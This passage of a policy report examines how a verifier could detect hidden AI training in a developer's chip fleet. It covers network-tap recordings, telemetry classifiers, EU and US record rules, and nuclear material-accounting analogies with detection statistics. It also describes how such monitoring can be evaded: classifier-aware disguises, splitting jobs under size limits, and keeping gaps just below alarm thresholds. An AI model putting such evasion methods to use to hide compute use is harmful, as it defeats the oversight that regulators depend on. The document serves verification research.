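To avoid relying on the developer's chips, Cankaya's design would use devices called network taps to record traffic to and from the AI servers. The developer would store the recordings, and the verifier would receive only signed hashes of them. Later, the verifier would choose random samples, which the developer would have to load into a secure, isolated computer environment. That environment would repeat the computation and disclose only what both sides had agreed on, such as whether the work was training.

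The draft sets demanding goals for the system, which should fit existing hardware, use existing components, and be ready in weeks or months. Each recording should identify a single pass through a model, the hardware that performed it, and the time. Extra measures against hidden work include compute accounting and wiping the chips' memory.

Cankaya expects totals alone, such as a model's training operations or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to detect covert development. The cancelled job supports this, because its totals add up whether it trained a maths model or an agent. But the totals do limit how much work the taps could have missed.

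The design assumes two hostile states with highly capable hackers, so a domestic regulator might need a less demanding version. It is explicitly a draft, written to attract criticism. One open problem is how to handle a hash mismatch, which can result from either cheating or a random hardware error. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate one.

### Recognising training from chip readings

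A chip's sensor readings could help check the claim that it was idle or serving users. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well such readings identify training. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing down, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, each recorded once a second. None of the readings reveals the model or its data.

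The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs, and 185 were runs of other kinds, such as video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. (The paper's counts of distinct workloads vary between 149 and 162.) The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else.

They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts readings into categories, to detect whether a chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time. To see how it handled unfamiliar disguises, they withheld one family of disguises from its training data and then tested it on that family. Over five rounds, they designed new disguises and then improved the classifier.

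| Test | Share of training detected |
|---|---|
| Unseen disguises on several chips at once | 99.6–100% |
| Unseen disguises on one chip, without knowledge of the classifier | 93.8% on average |
| Unseen disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

Energy use helps a verifier because training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. The computer also has to calculate how to change the weights. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer time but can't avoid it.

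The results are less reassuring for agent training in a frontier fleet, because the paper's categories of training run don't include reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, most chips may be generating rollouts, which is inference. A classifier could correctly label those chips "not training" while they helped to train an agent, and only the chips that update the model would look like training.

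False alarms would also be common. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the readings from other work. At that rate, it would flag about 15,300 of 500,000 chips serving users at any moment, while a run like MiniMax-M1 uses 512. The verifier could look for chips that are flagged repeatedly over several days, which would remove many random errors but not those caused by an unusual permitted job. The test runs were short, averaging about five chip-minutes each, and used at most eight chips.

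The researchers acknowledge that the method works only if the developer can't alter the readings. Chips would need a protected way to read the sensors, a signature on the data, and a check that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. A cloud customer can't easily tamper with a provider's sensors, but a developer that runs its own data center controls all the software.

Other researchers are trying to avoid this dependence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses separate hardware to measure the current flowing to an H200, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also uses physical signals. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores signals that remain observable without trusted firmware. These signals indicate how actively a chip is computing, so they could reveal that a supposedly idle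 chip is in use.

### Comparing estimates and using cloud bills

A regulator could begin with simpler checks. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest comparing two estimates of a model's training compute, one based on the number of chips and their speed, running time and utilisation, and the other on the size of the model and its training data. The regulator could add a third estimate based on energy use.

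This would be easy to introduce, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study would treat only a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. For a job that takes 21.6 million chip-hours, even a factor of two could hide 10.8 million chip-hours, as much as 5,000 H100s supply in 90 days. A developer could also supply false inputs that agree with each other.

Cloud providers could supply independent evidence, because they already collect data for billing and performance monitoring. Their records show how many chips a customer had, for how long, and how the chips were connected, which sets an upper limit on how much training the customer could have done. These records would reduce the slack at developers that rent their chips, but they are weaker evidence if the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as at Google.

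The study also identifies a legal obstacle, since about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. It suggests a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the data to prove that the developer complied.

### What developers must already record

The EU AI Act requires records of training compute, but it organises them by model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must document how it trained a model and what computational resources and energy it used, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The duty applies to models the developer places on the EU market. The Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

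The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to calculate the compute. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their annex on training compute covers slack very unevenly:

- **Idle chips.** The annex doesn't mention spare chips or chips held in reserve.
- **Failed work.** Developers must count private synthetic data they generated for training and then discarded. If they generated 100 samples and kept ten, they count all 100. They can leave out experiments in generating such data if these failed and they threw the results away.
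- **Research.** Developers can leave out exploratory projects that improved a model only through what people learned from them. They can also leave out evaluations and the training of auxiliary models.
- **Efficiency.** A developer that estimates compute from its hardware has to use the chips' average utilisation. This is the one kind of slack the calculation addresses directly, and only for the model in question.

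The European Commission also accepts an error of 30% in the reported total. For a model that took 100 million chip-hours, that is 30 million chip-hours, more than the 21.9 million in the frontier-scale agent run. The margin is reasonable for its purpose of deciding whether a model exceeds a size threshold, but it would be far too wide for checking a whole fleet.

Erben and colleagues' measurement guidance would also normally exclude "discarded branches or failed experiments". Neither document was meant to account for all of a developer's chips, so a regulator could ask for every file the Act requires and still have no record of most of the slack.

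US state laws focus on how developers manage their models' risks. Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws without that requirement. The Illinois audits start in 2028 at the earliest. The auditor will examine whether the developer met its obligations under the law and assess its internal controls for doing so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

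*IL SB0315* (2026), LegiScan's summary of the Illinois bill, lists duties that include publishing a risk framework and reporting on new models and serious incidents. It doesn't list a duty to record how the developer used its chips. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor will have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Those could include compute records if the auditor needed them to check part of the framework, such as how the developer handles risks from using models internally. They would not normally include a list of spare chips or cancelled jobs.

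Federal arrangements are less clear. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft bill that would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers. The government already has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but had not published it by 9 September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it covered compute. The accord Trump and AI companies reached later that month is also voluntary.

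### Cost, trade secrets and the burden on researchers

Some records would cost much more than others. A developer could add purpose and outputs to its job ledger by changing its scheduler, while network taps would require new equipment in every data center. Cankaya thinks political and commercial acceptance will depend on keeping the cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. Nobody has built the whole system, so these figures are targets.

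Some monitoring also slows the chips down. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method based on detailed software profiling that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, which is far too much for continuous use. They chose the nine basic readings to avoid this. Shavit's snapshots interrupt the work, and in a large job the other chips may have to wait, so the proposal is to take them as rarely as possible.

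Developers also have good reason to protect their models, data and methods. Hashes reduce this risk by letting the verifier hold evidence without being able to read it. The secrets are at risk only when an inspector checks a sample, so Cankaya puts that step in an isolated environment. But even a list of jobs with their sizes and purposes could reveal a company's research priorities, and a rival state would value it. The Illinois law takes a more conventional approach by requiring auditors to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper.

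For researchers, the main burden is describing their work. A short form for each large job would take little time, and AI agents that launch experiments could fill it in from their instructions. Small jobs could be exempt, but the size limit should apply to the combined total of all jobs that continue from the same checkpoint. Otherwise a developer could split DeepSeek-R1's 147,000 chip-hours into 147 jobs of 1,000 each and describe none of them.

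In Illinois, large developers will have to keep each full audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. A job ledger is small enough to keep for just as long. Checkpoints are much larger, so the developer and verifier would have to agree on which ones to keep and when an inspection has to happen.

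## When an unexplained gap is evidence of a violation

Even with good records, a developer will have some chip-hours that neither a declared use nor documented slack explains. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar gaps for decades. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) checks that civilian nuclear plants don't supply material for weapons. It calls the gap "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

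**MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock**

Opening stock plus receipts minus removals is the amount a plant should hold according to its books. Closing stock is the amount the operator finds in a stocktake. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book amount minus the closing stock. At a plant that handles only countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an investigation. Plants that process powders and liquids rarely reach zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to equipment. MUF is negative if the operator finds more than the books show.

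Chips can be counted, so a single serial number missing from the register needs an explanation. Their use is harder to account for exactly, because a verifier can only estimate how many chip-hours a job needed.

For powders and liquids, inspectors compare MUF with its standard deviation (σ), which measures how far errors alone typically move the result from zero. The IAEA usually treats a gap as significant if it exceeds two or three σ. It expects σ to be about 1% of the material at plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and 0.5% at plants that make plutonium into new fuel.

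### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan's Tokai plant began extracting plutonium from used fuel in 1977. In January 2003, the government disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kg less than expected, about 3% of the total. Dawn reported that this was enough for 25 nuclear bombs; the IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for one. Technically, the gap was a "shipper/receiver difference", the difference between the estimated plutonium in the fuel sent to the plant and the amount measured there.

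Two months later, the government said it could explain all but 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003):

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Mixed with highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed during storage | 29 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

Independent evidence supported the largest item. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the liquid waste at random. By 1998 the results had shown that the operator's figures were wrong. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

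But in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) questioned how the government could give such precise figures when plutonium in waste and fuel tubes is so hard to measure. The remaining 59 kg would also be enough for seven bombs.

Some of the missing material was still inside the plant. Tokai stopped processing fuel in 2007, and its operator began clearing out the leftover material in 2022. *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process* (Kato, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023) describes how workers dissolved and measured powder that had collected around the machine that cut up the fuel. This reduced the plant's cumulative shipper/receiver difference, though the paper doesn't give the amount.

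A separate fuel factory at Tokai had a gap of about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Officials said the plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). Measurements of the dust in place were uncertain by about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth even if the measured dust matched the whole gap. Kuperman and colleagues report that the operator spent $100 million to remove, clean and replace equipment, which brought the gap below 10 kg.

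Small gaps still occur. Japan's Cabinet Office lists an apparent loss of 3.2 kg of plutonium at the country's reprocessing plants in 2025, a year in which they separated none (*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, 2026). The IAEA nevertheless concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use.

A gap can also reflect a real loss that involves no theft. At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the first warning was a discrepancy that the company's accounting staff noticed in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. If they had dismissed it as measurement error, the leak would have continued.

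### The same test on a million chips

If a verifier could account for the reference fleet's chip-hours with a σ of 0.5%, the IAEA's figure for plutonium fuel factories, one σ over a year would be 43.8 million chip-hours. That is twice what a run on 10,000 chips for three months would use. The 0.5% figure is optimistic, since Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6% even with robust auditing.

The verifier could wrongly accuse an honest developer or miss a violation. If errors in measuring the gap follow a normal distribution, setting the alarm threshold at 1.645σ, or 72 million chip-hours, limits false accusations to 5% of honest developers. But the hidden run would add only half a σ to the gap, so the verifier would catch it 13% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 21.9 million chip-hours, the size of the run, would let the verifier catch it half the time, but 31% of honest developers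 would be wrongly accused.

A verifier that allows 5% false alarms can catch 95% of violations only if the hidden training reaches 3.29σ, or 144 million chip-hours. That is more than six 10,000-chip runs. For a large reprocessing plant, Kuperman and colleagues put the equivalent threshold at 246 kg of plutonium, enough for 30 bombs. They report that the IAEA could not meet its original goal of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth, so it adopted a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect. To catch a single 10,000-chip run at the same error rates, a compute verifier would need a σ of about 0.08%.

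With the same percentage error, a verifier has much less chance of catching the run in a larger fleet:

| Fleet (H100-equivalents) | 0.5% of a year's chip-hours | Chance of catching the 10,000-chip run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.44 million | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 million | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 43.8 million | 13% |
| 4,000,000 | 175 million | 6% |

Random errors partly cancel out in larger fleets. If a verifier misjudges each of 10,000 equally large jobs by 10%, independently of the others, the error in the total is only 0.1%. Systematic errors don't cancel, so a verifier who assumes an efficiency 1% too low for every job will misjudge the total by about 1%, however many jobs there are.

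Checking the balance more often also helps if the developer does the hidden run within one quarter. The run would then add two σ to that quarter's gap, and the verifier would catch it 64% of the time. If the developer spread the run over the year, the chance of catching it would fall to 13% in each quarter. With four tests a year, an honest developer would also have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

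A verifier should therefore add up the gaps over several periods, as the IAEA does. CNIC's *Data*, a page from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, points out that plutonium gaps that are each too small for a bomb can add up to enough for one.

A gap is stronger evidence of a violation the more likely it would be if the developer were cheating than if it were honest. Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer did the 10,000-chip run. A gap of 43.8 million chip-hours in the yearly account should raise this only to 7%, because an honest developer could easily have the same gap. If the verifier instead suspects that the run took place in one particular quarter, a gap of 21.9 million chip-hours in that quarter should raise the estimate to 28%. A 28% chance would justify an investigation but not a finding of guilt.

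### What random inspection adds

A developer can hide training without leaving a gap by recording the chip-hours as something else. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of concealing missing nuclear material. In "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the operator leaves the missing material in the unexplained total and hopes it looks like measurement error. In "diversion into D" (the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors'), the operator falsifies the records so the books balance, and inspectors have to measure the material itself to find the loss.

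The IAEA also warns about "MUF tuners", entries such as waste or decay that an operator could use to adjust the gap to a convenient size. An operator could use entries for repairs and crashed runs the same way in a compute account.

To catch false records, the verifier can pick a chip and an hour at random and check the records of what the chip was doing. If a fraction f of all chip-hours went to hidden training, the chance that n independent samples include at least one of them is:

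**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

The 10,000-chip run uses 0.25% of the reference fleet's annual compute, so inspectors would need about 1,200 samples to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A run like MiniMax-M1's uses about 0.003%, so they would need about 100,000. If checking each sample took an hour, one inspector could check 1,200 in less than a year, but checking 100,000 in a year would take more than 50 inspectors.

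The verifier may not need a 95% chance of selecting a violation. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance. For the 10,000-chip run, those levels would take about 90, 280 and 920 samples, respectively. A 50% chance of being caught might be enough to deter a developer with a lot to lose.

The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises a violation in the sample. If the inspector recognises it with probability r, f becomes r × f, and the number of samples rises accordingly:

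| Chance of recognising a sampled violation | Samples for the 10,000-chip run | Samples for a run like MiniMax-M1's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,200 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 200,000 |
| 10% | 12,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even this is optimistic, because it treats each check as an independent chance to spot the violation. If the developer had a disguise that fooled the inspector every time, r would be zero and no number of samples would help. For example, an inspector who looked only at power readings would never distinguish agent training from permitted training.

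Honest jobs can also look suspicious. If 1% of honest samples were wrongly flagged, a check of 1,200 samples would produce about 12 false alarms and find, on average, three samples from the 10,000-chip run. A check of 100,000 samples for the smaller run would produce about 1,000 false alarms and still find only three real cases on average. The verifier would need a second, more careful check. If that check also wrongly flagged 1% of honest samples, and its errors were unrelated to the first check's, about ten of the 1,000 false alarms would remain.

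The samples also have to cover the whole year. On a day when the 10,000-chip run was active, checking 300 of the million chips would give an inspector a 95% chance of finding it. But a visit on a random day has only about a one-in-four chance of falling within the run's three months. The inspector should also choose samples by chip-hour rather than by job, because the run might be a single entry among millions in the job ledger.

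### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

Plutonium stays where it is until someone moves it or it decays, so Tokai's operator could still measure leftover powder 15 years after the plant stopped. A chip-hour can't be stored, so compute accounts have no opening or closing stock, and nobody can measure an hour after it has passed. The developer therefore has to record chip use as it happens. A verifier can still rerun part of a declared job to estimate how many chip-hours the job should have taken, but this doesn't show what the chips did in the remaining hours.

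A fleet's total chip-hours are easier to measure than the plutonium entering the Tokai plant, which had to be estimated. Counting the chips gives the total almost exactly, so nearly all the error comes from estimating how the developer used those hours.

Missing plutonium is dangerous in itself, but missing chip-hours are dangerous only if the developer used them to train a prohibited model. Finding that model would be much stronger evidence of a violation than any gap in the accounts. An unsuccessful search proves little, though, because a model, unlike plutonium, is easy to copy, and the developer could have kept a copy elsewhere.

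A verifier could try to account for resources other than compute. Baker and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms, staff, electricity and water on how specialised each is for large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Compute does relatively well on both. Data and algorithms take up little space, so they are easy to hide. Water has many other uses, and some data centers need very little of it. Electricity is the closest alternative, since large AI data centers often have their own substations or are next to power plants.

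### Responding to a gap

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence start by asking for clarification and take stronger measures only if needed. For agreements between states, they cite earlier research supporting a permanent commission of experts to deal with such questions promptly.

Suppose a quarterly account of the reference fleet leaves 30 million chip-hours unexplained, or 2.7σ. The developer replies that 13 million went to testing new chips, and power readings and installation dates support this. The remaining 17 million are just below the 5% alarm level for one quarter, but the verifier should keep investigating because they are more than three-quarters of what the 10,000-chip run needs. At Tokai, too, a plausible explanation for most of the gap left enough plutonium unexplained for several bombs.

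The next step is to look more closely at the part of the fleet where the gap arose. If all 17 million chip-hours are missing from one site with 100,000 chips, they make up 7.8% of the site's quarterly supply. If they all went to hidden training that an inspector would recognise, 38 random samples would give a 95% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues note that the cost of such investigations gives developers a reason to keep careful records.

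Interviews can test explanations that technical records can't. The verifier could ask a repair technician whether the listed chips were really broken, or ask a researcher to check the declaration for their own project. Baker and colleagues propose holding the interviews in a building that the verifier controls. Every employee's visit would last the same amount of time, so that the developer couldn't identify who reported a problem. As with whistleblowing, the results depend on what employees know and how loyal they are.

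If doubts remain, the verifier could ask for more intrusive access. An automated test that normally reveals only whether a job complied could give more detail. The developer's own staff, or eventually the inspectors, could also read the code. Such access puts trade secrets at risk, so Baker and colleagues would allow it only when milder steps have failed.

In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 a chip-hour, switching off the 100,000-chip site would cost $4.8 million a day. The shutdown would stop any training in progress there but would not affect a model the developer had already finished and copied.

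Baker and colleagues suggest that if a developer refuses to cooperate, the verifier could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and the rules could make the refusal itself an offence. Making the failure itself an offence would also suit cases where a required record is missing, since the verifier could penalise the developer without having to prove what the chips did. Before presuming that barred training took place, the verifier should need stronger evidence, such as a gap too large to be measurement error together with a refusal to let inspectors examine it.

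Cooperation has mattered in nuclear cases as well. The IAEA accepted that Japan had diverted nothing despite the gap at Tokai. In Iran, inspectors found a 19.8 kg discrepancy at a laboratory that held natural uranium, which is much less dangerous than plutonium. The discrepancy was still unresolved more than a year later. In 2012 the IAEA said it could not conclude that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. It based this on Iran's lack of cooperation, including its refusal to apply an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, rather than on the discrepancy alone.

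For gaps that remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability. Without such penalties, a developer could stay just below the alarm level every time. If it left 17 million chip-hours unexplained each quarter, it would have 68 million a year, enough for three of the 10,000-chip runs.
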